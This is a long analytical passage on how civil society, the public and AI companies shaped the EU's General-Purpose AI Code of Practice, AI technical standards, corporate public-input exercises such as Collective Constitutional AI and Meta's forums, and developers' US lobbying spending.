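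Article 56 makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for getting the code written. The office may invite developers and national authorities to "participate", while civil society organisations, academics and other experts "may support the process". The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *EU Takes Steps to Develop General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), treats this as encouragement to seek their input. That is much weaker than a right to take part, so the AI Office could probably have left civil society out.

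Signing the code makes it easier for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. If the code calls for outsiders to test a model for cyberattack skills, for example, a signatory that arranges the test can cite it when officials ask how it evaluated the model. A developer that hasn't signed may use its own method but must show that it works equally well. For signatories, the European Commission concentrates on checking that they follow the code. It also gave them a year's grace, until August 2026, to finish carrying out what they had promised. Since then, the Commission has been able to fine any developer that breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

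The European Commission stresses that the code "does not impose obligations" beyond the Act. That is legally correct, but if most developers sign the code, softening its wording weakens practice across most of the industry.

### From the first plenary to the final text

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported California's SB 1047, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and developers' internal governance. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting of all four groups. By the end, the Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions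 and 40 workshops.

| Stage | What any participant could do | What model developers could also do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, July to October 2024 | Answer a public questionnaire; attend the online plenary on 30 September | Meet the chairs on 23 October, before the first draft appeared |
| First draft, 14 November; second draft, 19 December | Read each draft, attend working group meetings, and comment in writing, normally within two weeks | Discuss the text with the chairs in separate workshops |
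| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Comment until the end of March; civil society groups then had one workshop of their own | Attend a fourth round of workshops |
| Final text, published 10 July 2025 | No further draft to comment on | Some US companies reportedly had private meetings and saw the latest version |

More than 430 people and organisations answered the questionnaire, including COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain. Officials had told respondents that the first draft would build on their answers. Anyone could read the published drafts, but only participants accepted by the AI Office could comment on them within the process.

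Most of what outsiders know about the meetings comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with the German group LobbyControl. Both organisations campaign against corporate influence on politics. They found that participants had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, a polling website, where others could vote for the questions they preferred. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, although some participants said it occasionally sidestepped controversial ones. Participants who wanted to speak had to book a slot in advance, and the deadline sometimes passed before the document under discussion had appeared. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said that she could respond to speakers only with emojis.

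Ranking questions by votes favours the largest group in the meeting. If 150 of 250 people present work for businesses and all vote for the same ten questions, a question backed by all 60 rights campaigners will not be asked. Campaigners could not easily organise against this. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and never got one, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

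Civil society groups were also short of time. Many had only one or two people to follow all four working groups, and the third draft arrived without notice, nearly a month late. The drafters were rushed too. They received more than 500 submissions per round on average and published the second draft only five weeks after the first.

About 15 US companies, nearly half of those on the reported list, were invited to the developers' workshops, along with some European ones such as Mistral AI. According to participants, the AI Office promised to share the minutes but did not. Other participants therefore could not respond to what the developers had told the chairs.

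### Three provisions, draft by draft

The list of systemic risks determines what every signatory must test for. The first draft named six, including large-scale discrimination. The second divided risks into two tiers, those developers had to address and those they only had to consider, and kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" in the first. Microsoft and Google then used identical wording in confidential papers to national governments to ask for it to be moved to the second tier. The third draft moved it there, and developers would have had to examine it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that the developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

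The companies probably had some influence, given the order of events, though this is not proof. Their identical wording suggests that they coordinated or copied from the same source, such as a trade association's paper. But the chairs also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", and a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. The chairs might have reached the same conclusion without Microsoft or Google, and the published drafts do not show whether they would have.

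The final text restored part of what campaigners had lost. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks of five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, for which the chapter gives non-discrimination as an example. Developers can no longer treat the whole second tier as optional, but they still judge whether a risk they find is systemic.

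Civil society groups had protested against the third draft in an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, and members of the European Parliament had also protested. The revision of that draft probably counts as uptake, though nobody can say how much of it is due to the campaigners rather than the politicians.

External evaluation fared better. The first draft already called for independent experts to test models before release. During the drafting, a coalition including the AI researcher Stuart Russell asked the people in charge to make independent checks mandatory, according to the European news site Pulse-Z. The third draft required outside assessment before release unless a model could be deemed sufficiently safe. The final text also requires it, with two exceptions. A developer may do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as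 a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days.

The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can test frontier models. Even so, the code requires more external evaluation than legislators kept in SB 53. An anonymous non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted external evaluation but had fought much harder over copyright, which may be one reason the requirement survived. Campaigners cannot claim sole credit for it, since the drafters had planned it from the beginning.

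Under the second draft's copyright rules, developers were to carry out "due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others, to check whether they contained protected works. Google and Microsoft complained that this reversed the burden of proof. In the third draft, developers had only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final chapter has no such measure. The final chapter has a firmer commitment to keep web crawlers away from known piracy sites. This helps authors in future, but not those whose books are already in a purchased or downloaded collection.

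### The dispute over privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their findings on interviews and leaked lobby papers. Nearly everyone they quoted about the process came from civil society or represented authors, and several spoke anonymously. They published before the chairs finished the final version, so they could not assess it. But one can confirm their main finding about access without relying on their sources.

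Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This contradicts the Commission's own account of the process, according to which developers were invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs in addition to the plenary.

The Commission justified those workshops by calling developers the "main addressees" of the code, which is a good reason to consult them. A developer's engineers may be the only people who know how long a test takes or whether a security measure would slow down their research, and they may be unwilling to discuss either in front of competitors' customers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Office had also brought in civil society groups that it did not have to include.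 These reasons do not explain why the other participants could not read a summary of the discussions. Google complained to the Commission that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders", which was true of the number of participants but not of their time with the chairs.

The drafting process did better at including participants than at explaining decisions to them. The chairs said little publicly about how they weighed one side against the other. In the preface to the third draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they described a collaborative effort by hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society, and said they continued to draw on the experience of both developers and working group members. The preface gave no reasons for changes to particular clauses.

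Fortune (2025) reported that some of the politicians who had shaped the AI Act also objected. In a letter to Virkkunen that March, they accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text that the co-legislators agreed", according to ANSA (2025). They called this dangerous and undemocratic. Habermas's rule that officials may not replace the legislators' aims supports their complaint. The restored reference to fundamental rights addressed some of the letter's objections, at least on paper.

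The companies also had a bargaining advantage outside the workshops, because the code was voluntary and they could refuse to sign it. Meta said in February 2025, months before the final text, that it would not sign. If the biggest developers had all refused, the AI Office would have had to assess each company's own methods separately, and the Commission would have had to explain an embarrassing failure. The US government's mission to the EU added to the pressure with a letter criticising the code.

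Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, a researcher at the non-profit Future Society, argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission was judging success by signatures. They alleged that a few leading US companies had obtained private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Both knew the field well, but they offered no documents to support this allegation. They also pointed out that the Commission could give the code general validity across the EU without any signatures, through an implementing act (a binding decision on how to apply a law).

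Civil society groups disagreed about whether to stay in the drafting process. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed. Like the activists in Young's example of the welfare board, they feared that their presence would make a weak result look respectable, but they thought the minimum requirements would fall further if they left. The final text gives some support to their decision, because the drafters strengthened the passage on fundamental rights after these groups protested. The groups had less success with public transparency. Signatories must publish a summary of their safety documents only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework regardless.

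Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) judged the process more favourably than the campaigners did. It acknowledged that the pace and the technical knowledge required had kept people out, but it praised the drafting as transparent and inclusive and called it a "playbook" for democratic decisions about AI. It also recommended that the AI Office help the drafters publish a report on the difficulties, including which meetings should be open and how to deal with lobbying. Such a report would be more useful if it listed the main requests behind each change.

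The campaign groups also objected to who organised the process. The Commission had hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the AI Office. Wavestone had won a partner award from Microsoft in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services built with several developers' products. Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the think tank's paying members. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the three organisations collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments.

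With 500 submissions a round, a busy chair may read only the summary, so it matters who writes it. No one has identified a comment that the contractors distorted or left out. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem from a democratic point of view.

In June 2025 the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions and can recommend changes but not order them. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they said the Commission had not responded to their criticism. Kroet, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, noted that an Ombudsman had warned the Commission in 2020 about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the subject. No finding on the 2025 complaint is publicly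 known. The complaint was not among the three AI inquiries that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho described as in progress in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

### Who signed, and who can still change the code

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the Commission's list of signatories.

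One of the three inquiries that Anjinho mentioned concerns the code. The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy a general-purpose model uses, including during its development. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, complained that the code excuses developers who lack the data (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). He had asked the Commission to correct this, but it replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate.

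Anjinho opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to explain this reply and to set out how it would decide whether to give the code general validity. If the Commission is right, a group that loses an argument over one clause cannot get that clause corrected later, because officials would have to reject the entire code to do it. Elected legislators could not correct a single clause either, unless they amended the Act.

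The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, so civil society's next opportunity to influence it should come by the summer of 2027. The office may propose a "streamlined" procedure for updates, which could spare small organisations another ten months of meetings or leave them out. Meanwhile, signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Only companies that make or may make general-purpose models can sign the code, so a rights group cannot join the taskforce by signing. How the taskforce interprets the code between reviews could affect developers' practice as much as a new clause would.

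When the European Commission later began work on a separate code for labelling AI-generated content, it again invited civil society organisations and academics, as well as companies, to apply to take part.

### Civil society in technical standards

Standards will eventually take over much of the code's role. The AI standards now being written for the Act cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not general-purpose models. The same organisations would probably write the standards for frontier models, so the current drafting process is still a good indication of how civil society might fare in that work.

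The standards are drafted by JTC 21, a committee that two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. When the committee finishes a draft, anyone may comment on it through a national body, and the national bodies then vote. If the Commission accepts the result and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The EU's Court of Justice has held that such standards form part of EU law.

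Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies and consultancies. The European Commission instead cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The figures may differ partly because a self-employed consultant could count as business in the first and as independent in the second. Outsiders cannot check this because the official list of members does not show their employers and the questionnaire results are on a password-protected platform.

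Civil society groups have a firmer position in standard-setting than they had in the drafting of the code. A 2012 EU regulation provides for the participation and funding of organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests. The Commission pays an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). This funding covers all their work on standards, not just AI. ANEC has experts in every working group on AI. The trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness, which informs outsiders about the committees' work through ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when the standards organisations last reported a figure.

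Working documents are confidential, and a code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about who said what. A union expert who hears a company argue for a weaker safeguard generally cannot name the company in public. She can object inside the committee, but journalists and voters cannot judge the company's reasons.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudswoman about this in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which make members' affiliations and meeting minutes public. The Commission refused, arguing that those rules also forbid conflicts of interest and would therefore exclude every AI company, depriving the committee of expertise it needs. That argument is sound for conflicts of interest, but the Commission could ask members to disclose their employers without excluding any of them. The Commission also argued that publishing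 preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of the standards organisations, which sell the finished standards.

In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho credited the Commission with efforts to make the process inclusive but found that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to establish whether the Commission can legally require the standards organisations to be more open. If it cannot, EU legislators would have to change the 2012 regulation before citizens could find out who is writing the standards.

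## Public input exercises run by AI developers

AI developers can set their own rules on matters such as whether a chatbot may write erotica or campaign speeches, without waiting for a standards committee. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked members of the public what these rules should be. Because the rules are company policies rather than formal rules, the companies could adopt what people asked for without a legislature's consent.

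### Writing a constitution by vote

In 2023 Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on a list of principles that it called a constitution. In this method, called Constitutional AI, an AI model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model in training learns from many such choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that people outside the company can read and debate such a list, which is much harder to do with thousands of separate judgments by paid raters. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public input into technology, wanted to know whether the public could write the list.

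*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a public input exercise. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers invited only people who had recently both read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced too many junk answers. They expected the filter to introduce little bias, since a poll had found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. That is weak support, because far more people have heard of a product than have both read about it and discussed it.

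Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Anyone who had voted on 30 could add a new one. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything off the subject, which left 275. It rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because rewriting the constitution would not give the model any means of reporting a crime.

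The software next looked for people who had voted alike and found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. It scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of the larger group that agreed by the estimated share of the smaller group that agreed. If the larger group were exactly twice the size of the smaller, and 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller agreed with a statement, overall support would be 77% but the score would be only 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group supported would score 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included.

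*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because the formula lets the smaller group block a principle that the larger one likes, though it doesn't help the smaller group get its own priorities in. The cut-off had no democratic basis. The team took enough of the highest-scoring statements to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, mainly so that training would run smoothly.

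Staff merged statements with the same meaning and reworded them as instructions. For example, they changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the resulting list overlapped with those in Anthropic's own list. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more of its instructions described what to do than what to avoid.

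The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public constitution and the other the baseline. They scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. It also behaved differently in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the baseline model declined to answer.

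Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the model followed any particular principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this. Participants voted on statements written by strangers but never discussed anything with one another, and nobody asked them what the model should do when two principles conflict. The exercise was therefore closer to a poll with open-ended questions than to deliberation.

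The website told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Anthropic used the constitution they produced to train a research model, but used only one clause, on disability, to train a model that it released to customers. Anthropic's own list had no specific principle on accessibility, so the public's input did lead to this change, though it was a change to a company's policy. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer constitution that explains its reasoning, and the clause has probably lost whatever separate effect it had.

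### OpenAI's grants and its thousand reviewers

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for outside experiments in letting the public decide how AI systems should behave, but said the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. The recipients built prototypes for collecting and combining opinions, and OpenAI then set up a small team to build on them. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

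The main exercise followed that August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 English-reading participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. The exercise was about the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, but participants did not read it. OpenAI chose prompts on contentious subjects and wrote four possible answers to each. Each participant ranked the answers for 5 to 20 prompts and explained each ranking.

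OpenAI had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80% figure needs some caution because OpenAI acknowledges that it had earlier trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have ranked popular answers highly even where the text of the Spec did not clearly support them.

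Where people and the ranking model differed, OpenAI had a reasoning model look for patterns and propose new wording, while a researcher read the participants' explanations and did the same by hand. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people wanted models to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. They accepted a change on political content written for a broad audience but not proposals on erotica or on political content tailored to particular people, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

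The reviewers had a decent reason to hesitate over tailored political messages. Participants considered each prompt on its own, and a message that looks harmless in a single conversation could be used to manipulate people if someone generated ten million versions. But the organisers could have raised this concern with the participants and asked them to reconsider, as a citizens' assembly would have done. OpenAI did not check the final wording with them either.

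OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. The highest rules include those meant to stop a model from contributing to catastrophic harm. The public therefore has more influence on matters such as tone and political balance than on the dangers that California's SB 53 and the EU code address.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions continued investment in collective alignment and credits public feedback with many changes to the Spec since 2024. Staff from across the company approve the Spec's final text.

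### Meta's forums

Meta's community forums come closest to deliberation as theorists understand it. They use Deliberative Polling, a method developed by James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants answer a survey and read briefing materials, then talk in groups of 8 to 10 on a video platform where software manages speaking turns. They then question a panel of experts and take the survey again so researchers can see how opinions have changed.

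Meta's first forum on generative AI, in October 2023, brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024). A year later, 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed AI agents. Stanford helps to recruit the participants and publishes the results, but Meta chooses the topics, looking for ones that are significant, difficult and broad.

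Even a well-designed forum is limited by narrow questions. One of the two questions in 2024 was how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which presupposes that they should. The 2023 forum had produced what Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* calls an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should use people's past conversations, as long as users know about it. People may well want this, but the finding also suits a company that wants to personalize its assistant.

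Meta says that the 2023 forum helped its designers choose a more neutral default for AI agents, and that it will keep consulting the results. It also says that an earlier forum, on harassment in virtual worlds, directly influenced its decision to offer "mute assist", a speech detection tool, to people who build those worlds. Both claims are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them because Meta has not published what its teams were planning before the participants met.

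In November 2025, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta in a forum on AI agents with 503 people from India and the United States. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, CIP, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics vetted the briefing materials. This makes the forum more independent than one whose materials a company approves alone. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were not among the six companies.

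The participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, responded that their views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". A Commission vice-president had similarly said that an EU panel's proposals reinforced an existing commitment. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists the findings without naming a product or policy that changed. Stanford planned another forum with more companies for later in 2026.

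### How much power did the companies hand over?

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how far control has passed from a "unilateral authority", such as a company, to a democratic process. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes step by step from the driver to the machine. The table applies the levels to an invented case, a developer's decision about how dangerous a model may be before the developer must hold it back.

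| Level | What the public process does | Applied to a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The developer sets the threshold alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A panel makes recommendations, and the developer uses them as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The panel's threshold takes effect unless the developer vetoes or amends it under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
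| L3 | Binds the company | The panel's threshold takes effect if it is lawful and technically feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | The developer must convene a binding panel whenever a new model reaches a set level of capability |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies decide when panels meet, what they cover and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues place the public constitution "arguably" at L1. The participants' votes informed Anthropic's work, but Anthropic had not said in advance how it would edit the principles or why it might reject them. With such criteria the exercise could have reached L2, and a promise to adopt the result could have taken it to L3. The paper, two of whose co-authors work at Meta, also puts Meta's forums at L1 because they only inform decisions about products and policies. OpenAI's exercise belongs at L1 by the same reasoning, because its reviewers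 could weigh the public's preferences against anything else they thought relevant.

A process can reach a high level in the framework without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether the company was right to remove individual posts, regularly makes binding decisions and so reaches L4 for that task, but its membership is not designed to represent the public. The framework therefore also assesses the quality of the process, the company's ability to commit itself, and whether outsiders know about the process and can hold the company to its promises.

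The levels also don't measure how much a decision matters, so a company could claim L3 for letting a panel choose its chatbot's greeting. Even at L4, the company may decide in advance which subjects the public controls. Young's activist objected to choosing among options that others had narrowed, and so would not be satisfied below L5.

### Hearing the public before there is a law

Supporters of these exercises first point to timing. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* argues that companies are already releasing agents that act for their users, and so are in effect deciding how much freedom an agent should have. A developer can change a model's behaviour everywhere in a few weeks, while a statute might take three years and apply in one country. Ovadya and colleagues add that developers have the technical knowledge needed for informed decisions.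 They think industry could be a good place to improve public processes before governments adopt them.

This is a stronger case for consulting the public than for letting the developer choose the subject. Ovadya and colleagues say that a company has most reason to share a decision when the consequences fall on other people, those people cannot easily opt out, and the stakes justify the cost. Their examples include the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta instead asked mostly about the manners, opinions and settings of chatbots and agents, which users can sometimes change.

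Critics doubt that asking a better question would be enough. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, studied ChatGPT's feedback buttons, partly through a survey of 526 users, and found that the design encouraged quick, individual reports on performance and discouraged discussion among users. They considered deliberation as a remedy but concluded that deliberating on rules for a model's answers would not fundamentally change the balance of power between companies and the public. They would rather companies discuss with different groups what language models are for and where to use them.

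A company may also ignore what it hears. Rose, then at Meta, told Democracy Technologies after the 2023 forum that "the commitment is very real". By 2026 he was writing that companies had found many early exercises easy to keep separate from important decisions. No participant in these exercises had a right to a reasoned reply. OpenAI came closest to giving such a reply when it published the kinds of proposals it had rejected.

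The most political objection is that a company can point to its forums as a reason not to regulate it. Ovadya and colleagues could encourage this by telling companies that democratic processes cost much less than reacting to regulation or a forced break-up, though they also call government action crucial and do not offer forums as a substitute. Huang and colleagues worried that their own method might distract from public input into how companies are governed. OpenAI and Meta both opposed SB 1047 while they were running or funding such exercises, but the published accounts do not show either company citing an exercise against the bill, so for now this is more a risk than a practice.

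None of these exercises is known to have changed a formal rule. The closest example of official use involves the Collective Intelligence Project's own international surveys, the Global Dialogues. Describing its own influence in *Democracy and AI*, CIP says that Taiwan's digital ministry, the British and American AI safety institutes, Meta and Cohere used the surveys to test assumptions and to help decide what to evaluate.

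Stanford has used the same polling method on a statute, without a developer choosing the topic. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI law in October 2025. The law covers software that makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire, not generative AI.

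In California, a large developer could already give a public decision some legal weight. If it wrote a danger threshold chosen by a panel into its published safety framework, the threshold would become enforceable under SB 53, though the developer could still change it later.

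## Developers' lobbying, access to officials and control of information

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked the public for advice on their own policies, and they also advise governments on the laws that would bind them. Lobbying is legal, and legislators would write worse rules if they never spoke to developers. But a few companies have the money to follow every bill, they get private meetings with officials, and they hold most of the evidence about their models. They can therefore shape a rule before anyone else can question it.

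### Why governments listen to business

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known explanation of business influence in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, companies decide where to build, whom to hire and what to invest in. Officials cannot order them to build, hire or invest, but voters punish a government when the economy does badly. Officials therefore consider what companies need even without being lobbied, which gives business what Lindblom called a "privileged position". He later compared the market to a prison, because a reform that alarms investors is punished with job losses, even if nobody planned it.

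Companies sometimes openly threaten to leave a market or withhold products because of regulation. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* recounts that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. He soon withdrew the threat, which was hard to believe because leaving a market of 450 million people would cost far more than writing safety reports. Smaller threats are more credible, such as Meta's statement in July 2024 that it would withhold a new model from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable.

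In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that companies usually prevail on technical matters that few voters follow, and lose more often once voters start to care. Frontier AI now falls between these two cases. Many Americans told pollsters in 2026 that AI affected their vote, but very few will have read details such as the audit clause in a state bill.

The economist George Stigler described regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Suppose a safety rule would cost six developers $60 million each and be worth $2 to each of 300 million residents. The country would gain, because the rule is worth $600 million in total and costs $360 million. But each developer would save $60 million by blocking the rule, while a resident's $2 gain is too little to justify taking a morning off work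 to support it.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought people alleged capture too easily. They wanted evidence that a policy had moved away from the public interest and that the industry had intended this and acted to bring it about. It was not enough that companies liked a rule. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, and companies' management of information came up in nine.

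Gilens and Page's 2014 study is the most cited statistical evidence that US policy follows the preferences of the rich and the organised. They took questions on proposed policies from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 and estimated support among average citizens (at the 50th income percentile) and affluent citizens (at the 90th). They also scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries, and checked whether each policy was adopted within four years. When they looked at average citizens' preferences alone, moving from the lowest support to the highest raised the predicted chance of adoption by 64 percentage points. When they included all three measures together, the effect was 3 points for average citizens, 76 for affluent citizens and 56 for interest groups.

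The main objection, which Branham and his co-authors pressed, is that middle-income and affluent people wanted much the same things. The two groups' preferences correlated at 0.78, which makes it hard to separate their influence with a regression. Omar Bashir (2015) added that the full model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and that in his simulations it badly underestimated average citizens' influence. Gilens replied that the simulations rested on unrealistic assumptions.

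The finding on interest groups matters more for frontier AI than the finding on affluent individuals, and this objection does little to weaken it. Business groups' positions correlated slightly negatively with what average citizens wanted. The data end two decades before ChatGPT, so they are only a guide to where to look.

### What the lobbying filings record

Companies that employ federal lobbyists in the United States must report their lobbying costs every quarter. The table gives these costs in millions of dollars, rounded. The figures for the first half of 2026 are counts by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Its July analysis, *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), covers the second quarter, and Tech Oversight, another campaign group, reprinted its first-quarter figures. For the third quarter, Meta's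 figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and those for Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI come from filings reported by the Argentine news site Infobae. The last entries for Alphabet and Microsoft are their usual quarterly levels, as given in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
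|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 4.1 | 5.3 | Usually above 3 for Google |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 | Usually 2 or more |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives slightly different figures for the second quarter, $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft, probably because Issue One included filings by related companies.

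Meta spent about $19 million on lobbying in nine months, more than three times as much as Anthropic. The specialist AI companies' spending is growing faster, though. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million a year later, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By Issue One's count, the six companies in the table paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 535 members of Congress.

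The totals are not strictly comparable because companies may choose between two accounting methods. Infobae reports that OpenAI and Anthropic use the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, while Nvidia uses those in the tax code. The Act counts contacts with Congress and many senior federal officials, and the work of preparing for those contacts. The tax definition covers fewer officials but adds lobbying on state laws and attempts to sway the general public on legislation.

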